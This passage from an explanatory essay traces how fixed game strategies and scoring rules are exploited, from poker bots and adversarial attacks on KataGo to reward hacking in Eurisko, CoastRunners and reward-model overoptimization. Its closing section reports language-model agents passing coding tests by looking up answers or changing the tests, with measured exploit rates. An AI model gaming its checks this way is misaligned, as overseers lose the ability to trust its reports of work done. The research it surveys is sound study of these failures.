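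Every program tested, including those that placed second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, was more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses only the two compulsory bets, called blinds, which average 0.75 big blinds a hand. Programs that grouped their cards lost more than 3 big blinds a hand. A designer could avoid grouping the cards by allowing fewer bet sizes, but the exploiter then won heavily by using the missing sizes.

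These programs played well against other programs, so their tournament results gave little sign of how much they could lose. The exploiter could see the program's probabilities for every hand, while a human opponent in a real match learns about them slowly, mainly from the hands that both players show at the end.

### Libratus repairs itself overnight

In January 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals who specialised in that game. Over 20 days, it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, a margin unlikely to be due to luck. Its winnings totalled about $1.77 million in chips with no cash value.

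Libratus started with a strategy for a simplified version of the game, as PsOpti1 had. In the later betting rounds, it calculated a new, more detailed strategy during play that accounted for the opponent's exact bet, so the professionals could no longer gain much there by choosing an odd bet size. In the early rounds, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it had stored.

The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Overnight, part of the program listed the early bets that the professionals had made often and that were far from any size stored in its strategy. A supercomputer then calculated equilibrium replies to the most important of these and added them to the strategy, so the professionals' search for weaknesses helped determine which ones were fixed.

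Hyatt's patches to Crafty had lowered the score of particular pawn formations, and Mercilous found ways around the patches. Libratus instead calculated its reply to a bet by considering all the hands an opponent might hold, so it didn't need to guess how the professionals meant to use that bet. It also didn't try to exploit their habits, an approach that could have created new weaknesses in its play. No version without the overnight repairs played the match, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed.

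Another program, DeepStack, relied more on calculation during play. At each decision it worked out a new strategy, looking a limited distance ahead and using an evaluation function beyond that (Burch, 2017). This resembles Shannon's design for chess, but there is a theoretical limit on how far DeepStack's strategy can fall short of an equilibrium, which depends on the accuracy of the evaluation function. DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals.

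### Checkers and limit hold'em

Unlike the chess programs, some fixed strategies cannot be beaten, however long an opponent studies them. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that neither side can force a win in checkers, and their proof contains a strategy that never loses from the starting position.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer's team first calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the start of the game until they could connect the opening to these known results. The search was smaller than the number of positions suggests, because a strategy must answer every move by the opponent but needs only one good move for its own side each turn. With ten legal moves a turn, a full search of three moves by each side covers a million lines, but a strategy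 for one player covers only a thousand.

The checkers strategy doesn't need random choices. Both players see the whole board and move in turn, and the proof covers every possible reply, so an opponent who knows the strategy's next move in advance still can't beat it. In rock-paper-scissors the players choose at the same time, and in poker they hide their cards, so a predictable player gives away information that the opponent can use.

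Limit hold'em followed in 2015, when Michael Bowling and Neil Burch of the University of Alberta and two co-authors announced that they had essentially solved the two-player game. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. For each decision, it kept a running total of its regret about each action, meaning how much more it would have won by always choosing that action there. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive totals:

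probability of an action = its positive regret / the sum of all positive regrets.

If the totals are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −4 for folding, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. As both sides keep adjusting, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Cepheus also reset negative totals to zero, so an action that had done badly early on could return quickly if it became useful.

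MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory*, a lecture on poker, puts Cepheus's remaining exploitability at less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. In limit hold'em, a big blind equals a small bet. If results vary by about six big blinds a hand, as they did in the tests of PsOpti1, even a perfect opponent would need about 144 million hands for their lead to reach twice the random error. At 1,000 hands a day, this would take almost 400 years. The researchers called the game "essentially" solved because Cepheus's strategy still contains small errors, but nobody could show in a lifetime of play that they were winning because of them.

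The researchers put the strategy on a public website, where anyone could look up how often Cepheus would raise with a given hand. This did not make Cepheus easier to beat, because its exploitability, the limit on its average loss, is already calculated against an opponent who knows the whole strategy. Only its cards and random choices have to stay secret. If an opponent could predict its random numbers, as Nostradamus did with another program's in RoShamBo, the guarantee would no longer hold.

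The guarantee also covers only two-player games. With three or more players, one can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose because of what the others do to each other. Even in a two-player game, a solved strategy isn't always the most profitable. Against a very weak player, Cepheus would win less than a program designed to exploit that player's mistakes.

### Why chess engines have no such guarantee

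Chess must also have a fixed strategy for each side that guarantees at least the result both sides would reach with perfect play. White could publish such a strategy and the guarantee would still hold. But nobody has found one, or even proved whether White can force a win.

A strategy for one side has to cover only roughly the square root of the number of lines, which helped in checkers, but in chess the square root of Shannon's 10^120 is still 10^60, which is too many. Programs can reduce the work further by not searching the same position twice, but chess also has far more positions than checkers. By 2018 programmers had calculated tables for every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. An engine that uses these tables cannot misjudge a position they cover. Until the game reaches one, the engine depends on its evaluation function and a limited search.

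Exploitability is also less informative for a chess engine than for a poker program. If an engine always makes the same move in the same position, and one line beats it when it plays Black, the best opponent will play that line in every game, so the engine is as exploitable as it can be with Black. A program that falls for a four-move checkmate gets the same figure as one that has never lost but can be beaten by some line, because exploitability doesn't measure how hard that line is to find.

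Even with a copy of the engine, an opponent cannot calculate the best response by trying every line of play. The engine's replies are fixed, so the opponent only has to consider their own moves, but 30 choices a turn for 40 moves gives about 10^59 lines, and the engine takes time to choose each reply. People like Levy and Mercilous could try only a tiny number of these lines, and found winning ones by working out which kinds of position the engine misjudged.

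## Learned evaluation and the attacks on Go engines, 2016 to 2026

Levy and Mercilous beat programs that scored positions with hand-written rules, and many of the faults they used seem to come from that method. A programmer who gives every rook the same value will overrate some rooks, and cannot list in advance every position where this matters. If hand-written rules were the cause, blind spots should have disappeared once engines began learning from games how to evaluate positions. Go engines made this change in 2016, and chess engines followed.

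### From written terms to trained networks

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output gets closer to a known answer. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, used two kinds of network. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and was trained on about 30 million positions from games the program played against itself. Its policy network gave each legal move a probability, and was trained first on the moves of strong human players.

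DeepMind's later programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human games. They started with random weights and repeated a cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, using its network to guide a search.
2. It adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. It adjusts the network's estimate of each position towards the actual result of the game.
4. It uses the new network to play the next games.

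AlphaZero learned chess this way and beat Stockfish, which still had a hand-written evaluation, by 155 wins to 6 with 839 draws. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. For a time the engine still used the hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead, but the developers removed it in 2024. The Stockfish team called data from the Leela engine essential for training their networks when they released version 17. In the announcement of version 18, they reported having more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela available for training. Stockfish could therefore inherit some of Leela's mistakes, although the two engines search in very different ways.

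The new engines were much harder to exploit with the old methods. A network has no fixed value for a rook, so it can learn that a rook behind locked pawns is nearly useless, as Leela's network did with the trapped rook on b3. It also has no threshold between middlegame and endgame for an opponent to exploit. In Go, people had once given HandTalk and Many Faces large handicaps, but now the best professionals needed handicap stones against the new engines. Chess engines still had trouble with fortresses, and any limited search can have a horizon effect.

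### Lee Sedol's 78th move

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, an unexpected wedge between black stones in the centre of the board. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's policy network had given this move a probability of about one in 10,000.

The search used this probability to decide what to examine. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to its tree one at a time instead of examining every line to the same depth. In the common form of the method, the search chooses the next move to explore by taking the highest value of

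Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average score so far, P is its probability from the policy network, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The search rarely tries a move with a low P until N is very large. Suppose c is 1 and the search initially scores Lee's move 0.1 below the reply it expects (both figures are invented). If P is one in 1,000, the search first tries the move after about 12,000 visits to the position, and if P is one in 10,000, after about a million.

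Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was still about 70% on move 79 and fell only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that achieved nothing, much like the delaying moves Berliner had described in chess, and eventually resigned.

Lee had found a blind spot, but he could not turn it into an exploit because he had no way to bring about a similar position again. He lost the fifth game. AlphaGo Master, a later version, won all 60 of its games against top professionals.

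Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman had studied a related weakness in 2010. They defined a search trap of level k as a position where a player has a move that lets the opponent force a win within k plies. They found that shallow traps were common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, and much rarer in Go. UCT, the standard sampling-based search of the time, often missed traps five or seven plies deep, which a minimax search of that depth always finds.

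Sampling misses traps because it begins by averaging over the opponent's replies. If a move wins 90% of the time after 29 of the opponent's 30 replies but loses by force after the other, an even sample of the replies scores it 0.87, while minimax scores it zero. The sampling score also approaches zero as the search concentrates on the opponent's best reply, but the search may run out of time first. This helps explain why sampling worked in Go years before it worked in chess. AlphaZero's success in chess shows that a good policy network can compensate for much of this weakness by directing the search to the right replies.

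### Misleading an engine with meaningless stones

Lee had to find his move during a game, whereas *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that looked for similar failures automatically. It added one stone, or one of each colour, to positions from real games, in places where the additions made no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled.

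The researchers used KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go engine, as the judge, with 800 steps of search. A position qualified only if the added stones changed the judge's estimate of the winning chances by no more than ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the engine under test played a good move before the change and a move that lost at least 50 points after it. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group and won far more territory.

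When the attack added two stones and the engines did not use search, it succeeded on 92% to 97% of games for each of the four engines tested. Search made the attack harder. The table gives KataGo's results on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

| Search steps per move | Success with one added stone | Success with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
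| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The attack needed only one failure among the altered positions in a game, which numbered about 600,000 on average, so these rates do not mean that KataGo goes wrong in most positions. Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised as mistakes all of the bad moves by a network playing without search, and 70% of those by engines that searched.

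Lan and colleagues also found that the attacks worked partly because the networks relied heavily on which move had come last, and the added stones changed that move. When they averaged KataGo's output over two versions of the record with different last moves, the success rate against the network alone fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

However, an opponent cannot simply add stones to the board. In the altered record, KataGo has also just played a pointless move, and an attacker who could force it to do that would have easier ways to win. The experiment therefore found thousands of blind spots without showing how to exploit any of them.

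### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program to win complete games. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights. KataGo stayed the same throughout, as programs did during the Arimaa Challenge.

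They used a version of AlphaZero's training method, with these changes:

- The adversary started with random weights and played against the frozen KataGo instead of itself.
- It learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to play like KataGo.
- When it searched, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own policy network. Unlike a minimax program, it could therefore plan for the mistakes its opponent would actually make.
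- Its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. When it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched.

The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo was using, every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary took one corner for itself and scattered stones it could not defend through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with most of KataGo's territory scoring nothing.

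Against KataGo without search, this attack won 99.9% of games. It took about 20 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary would lose if the games were judged the way people normally judge them.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch by hand that stopped KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside completely safe territory. The patch left KataGo about as strong as before, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it learned a way to win that did not depend on the scoring rules.

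### The cyclic attack

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attack works like this:

1. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will try to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
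4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists games in which the adversary beat the patched program, which was playing without search, by 106 to 138 points.

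Wang and colleagues also tested the attack against KataGo without the passing patch. A visit is one pass through the search tree and normally adds one position to it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance, but more search clearly helped KataGo, though it did not make it safe. The adversary used only 600 visits, and using more did not improve its results.

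The adversary beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This is good evidence that the adversary was exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go overall. Training it took the equivalent of about six years on one V100 GPU, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Other engines besides KataGo were also vulnerable. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, working separately, trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary had never played either program before and used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

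People adapted the attack better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the project was running on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players used the attack to defeat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

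Pelrine had learned what kind of position the engines misjudged, as Levy had in chess, and could steer each game towards it in a different way. A memorised sequence would have been of little use because the programs chose different moves.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary using only 32 visits per move.

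Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired network for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but with a slightly different method.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. They trained new attackers against each one, because a repair that stops an old attacker can easily fail against a new one. The table includes the 2023 result for comparison. The cost column gives the attacker's total training as a share of the defended network's.

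| Defended network | New attack | Cost | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
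| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, "atari" version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

#### More practice positions

The first of the three repairs was KataGo's own. Its December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a year, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The developers added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. By May, another attacker was winning 75% of games by capturing a larger, longer ring of stones.

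In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary arranged its stones so that KataGo would needlessly let it capture two stones with one. Normally KataGo could capture that one stone straight back. Here the superko rule forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier whole-board position, so a dead group of the adversary's came back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of moves that superko makes illegal, but its estimates for these positions hardly change when the rule does. Superko affects so few ordinary games that training probably taught the network little about when it matters. The weakness is only two or three moves deep, and extra search fixes it more easily than the cyclic weakness.

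#### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues then automated the contest by training a network against the current attacker, training the attacker against the improved network, and repeating this nine times. The network played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, each new version could usually beat all the earlier attackers.

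The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the final network at 65,536 visits. The researchers also tested the defence by training a new attacker outside the nine rounds, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits. This attacker left many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move, while a long ring formed. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, it began by inducing the network to make bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally strong and efficient.

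This attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made the network considerably harder to attack when it searched for long enough. But the final version was weaker than the ordinary KataGo network the researchers had started from, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer, the design behind large language models, can compare distant points directly. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine with a transformer network. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move. The engine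 won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, because the transformer had received little training, but the retraining alone took less compute than training the transformer. Convolution cannot be the whole explanation for the vulnerability, although it might make the problem worse.

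Training by self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays itself seldom encounters large rings, because neither side has learned to make or attack them. Rings also take many forms, varying in size, in the strength of the group inside, and in how many empty points each side has left. A network can learn to handle one form without learning the others, and an attacker needs only one that the network still gets wrong.

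A beginner who understands the attack can counter all these versions the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of empty points. Tseng and colleagues estimated that an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time. The engines had trained on far more examples than any amateur had seen but had not learned this general rule.

### Newer networks and a human win in 2026

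Networks that combine convolution with transformer layers may resist the cyclic attack better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolution, and the other also had some transformer layers. Games against the original cyclic adversary started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, and each position was played 30 times. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of the games and the mixed one in 24%.

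The mixed network was also better at predicting the outcome of ladders, the long chases across the Go board, getting 80% right compared with 59% for the other network. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also done well against the old adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, before a retrained adversary beat it easily.

KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer errors in complicated fights. This is evidence about ordinary positions and doesn't show whether the new network can resist a newly trained cyclic attacker.

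In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He had studied the program for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and many experts had thought even one win would be a success. Some had suggested he might need a six-stone handicap.

In the second game KataGo chose a long, complicated opening sequence, and Shin followed it correctly for more than 50 moves, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The sequence settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Shin later cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points. He did not win either game by capturing a ring.

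Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it tended to avoid desperate risks when behind. A program trained on even games against itself may not learn how to set problems for a weaker opponent who starts with an advantage. But Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap.

Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones and won, whereas Shin received two. The 11-stone difference is a rough estimate of how much the cyclic attack was worth. The true figure could be larger, since Shin is far stronger than Pelrine, but the two men also faced different versions of KataGo, and the one Pelrine beat had not yet been trained against the attack.

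### Why chess has no equivalent attack

No comparable attack on a leading chess engine appears to have been published, though researchers have found individual positions that engines misjudge. In 2023, for example, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that Leela's estimate sometimes changed sharply when they mirrored a position in a way that should have made no difference. Fortresses are a more dependable weakness, but they usually only save a draw for the weaker side. To win, an opponent needs the engine to make a further mistake, as Rybka did.

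Several features of chess probably make its engines harder to exploit than Go engines. Stockfish searches millions of positions a second and examines forcing replies thoroughly, so it is likely to catch a misjudgment that would lose material within a few moves. In Go, a ring of stones can stay in danger for dozens of moves while both sides play elsewhere. Go also has 361 points to chess's 64 squares, so there is much more room for large patterns that never appear in training. An engine that slightly misjudges a chess position can often still draw, whereas Go games under the usual computer rules almost always have a winner.

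It is also possible that nobody has tried hard enough to find a similar attack on chess engines. The cyclic adversary needed thousands of days of computing and the ability to consult KataGo's policy network at every step. Stockfish has no policy network, so an attacker would have to predict its moves by running its search, which is much slower. Leela has one, so it would be a more natural target. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

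### Finding and repairing a flaw nobody wrote

People played against KataGo and analysed games with it for more than three years before anyone used the cyclic attack. Some programmers already knew that Go networks misjudged groups that loop back on themselves, but they had not turned this into a way to win. Mercilous found his attack on Crafty by playing against the program on a chess server. Finding the one on KataGo took a specially trained program and about six years' worth of computing on one processor. Both attacks were easy to copy afterwards.

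Hyatt could find the line in Crafty's source code that gave a trapped bishop its full value, but nobody can find a line in KataGo that gives rings the wrong value. Wang and colleagues instead compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer. In the 26th, a few channels differed strongly, and training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. This shows roughly where the network handles rings, but not what calculation it gets wrong or how to correct it.

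The repairs also differed in how much they protected against. The rule against early passing ended that attack completely, because a programmer could state exactly which moves to forbid. No one has written an equally exact rule for rings into KataGo, so the developers had to rely on examples, and each set protected the network mainly against attacks like the ones it contained. Hyatt had the same problem with the Mercilous attack, even though he could read every line of his program.

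Stopping a known attack takes fairly little computing. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore thought that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go engine, if researchers could find new ones with less computing. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the engine keep learning while people attack it, so that an attacker would no longer have a frozen copy to practise on.

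## From game engines to fixed scoring rules in general, 1981 to 2026

The adversary that beat KataGo was a program trained to find flaws in a fixed opponent. A program can also find flaws in a fixed scoring rule that isn't part of an opponent, such as the rulebook of a contest or the tests that decide whether software works. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program that learns from rewards gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. People then have to patch the rule that the program exploited.

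### A fleet of rocks

Trillion Credit Squadron was a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each entrant designed a fleet of warships under published rules, with a budget of a trillion credits, and pitted it against the other fleets. In 1981 the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko. The program proposed designs using rules of thumb, which it could also revise, and tested the designs in simulated battles.

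The fleet won every round, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, according to *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a web page quoting Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Lenat later gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

Of the 96 ships in the 1981 Eurisko fleet, 75 were armoured missile ships with asteroids for hulls and an agility rating of only 2, according to the list that forum user collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. Some retellings instead describe a swarm of agile little ships. A draft of new rules by Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, supports the list. Housman wrote that "Rocks" with nuclear missiles had won the tournaments, when many people had expected sleek "Star Destroyers" to win, and that some games had run for more than 400 turns without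 a result.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with Eurisko. It is not clear what they changed. When a Traveller player named Pete tried to reconstruct both tournaments 35 years later, he found that accounts disagreed about which special rules had applied. Housman's draft contains proposals, which the organisers may not have adopted. The surviving copy seems to come from Lenat's own directory on a Stanford computer, so he may have had months to prepare. In one retelling, Eurisko found that a fleet could gain by destroying its own damaged ships.

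The organisers could make the 1981 fleet obsolete by changing the rules, but Eurisko could test designs under any new rules just as it had under the old ones. Crafty's programmer had a similar problem with Mercilous, who found new variations after each patch.

### Circling for points

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the ones that lead to higher scores more likely. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing it. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

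In an example with invented figures, a normal race takes 96 seconds and passes 30 targets, and a circle in the lagoon takes eight seconds and hits three. In 96 seconds the boat can complete 12 circles and hit 36 targets, 20% more than in the race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such bonuses can change which strategy scores best unless they are "potential-based", which means that each place on the course has a value and the boat receives the change in value as it moves. Going from a place worth 40 to one worth 50 earns 10 points, and going back loses them. If later points count as much as earlier ones, a full circle earns nothing overall.

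This repair works because a designer can define progress round a racecourse exactly. For less clear goals, OpenAI suggested having programs imitate people, asking people to rate the programs' behaviour, or working out a sensible goal from many similar games. It warned that a program trained by the last method might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and wrongly apply that where the consequences were much more serious.

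### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. A policy, π, is a complete way of behaving. J₁(π) is the average total reward it earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

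In other words, a program can switch from π′ to π, raise its score and do worse at what its designers wanted.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares two policies under the true reward and two possible proxies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy that counts the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
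|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it scores the worse policy higher. The proxy with two rooms gives both policies the same score. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, this proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen.

The two-room proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. This policy averages 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy. Always cleaning the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the coin toss scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

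Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a program can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average rewards change in proportion as one policy is blended into another. Suppose a homeowner values a clean kitchen as much as a clean attic, but the proxy rewards only the attic. A policy that cleans the attic half the time then scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen, although it is worth less to the homeowner. Restricting the program to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem.

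With a finite list of policies, a useful and unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, any useful proxy must do the same, so there is nothing to simplify. A designer also can't use the theorem to tell whether a proxy they have written is safe.

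Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. One wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no program would encounter it in training. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so a proxy that undervalues doing so causes little harm. Shannon's material count is hackable by this definition, yet engines that relied heavily on material still became very strong. The theorem shows that nearly every simplified score has exploitable errors somewhere, but not how easily a program will find them.

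### A score that rises while quality falls

Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Later that year, other researchers measured what happens when a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trains harder and harder on a flawed score. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

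1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance.

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues needed a true score to compare with the proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one reward model as the "gold standard" and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

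They used two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as a chess engine picks the best-scoring of its legal moves. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

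R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 0 |

A developer who stopped at 20 would get the best model. One who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop.

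Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original version. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models started out better and gained less from training than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

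Later researchers found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. These models also got worse if training moved them too far from where they started. Correcting for the tendency to prefer long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly took the proxy as given, and asks how much optimisation a fixed amount of preference data can support.

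### How often language models game their tests

Developers now also train language models as agents, which can run programs and edit files. For coding tasks, the reward often depends on whether the code passes tests. An agent can sometimes pass without solving the task, for example by looking up the answer or changing the tests.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured this by planting exploits in text games. Because they knew where each exploit was, a program could record when an agent used it, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. They tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model played every game in five series of three, and a series counted as hacked if the agent used an exploit at least once.

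| Planted exploit | Average share of series hacked |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A way to change what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

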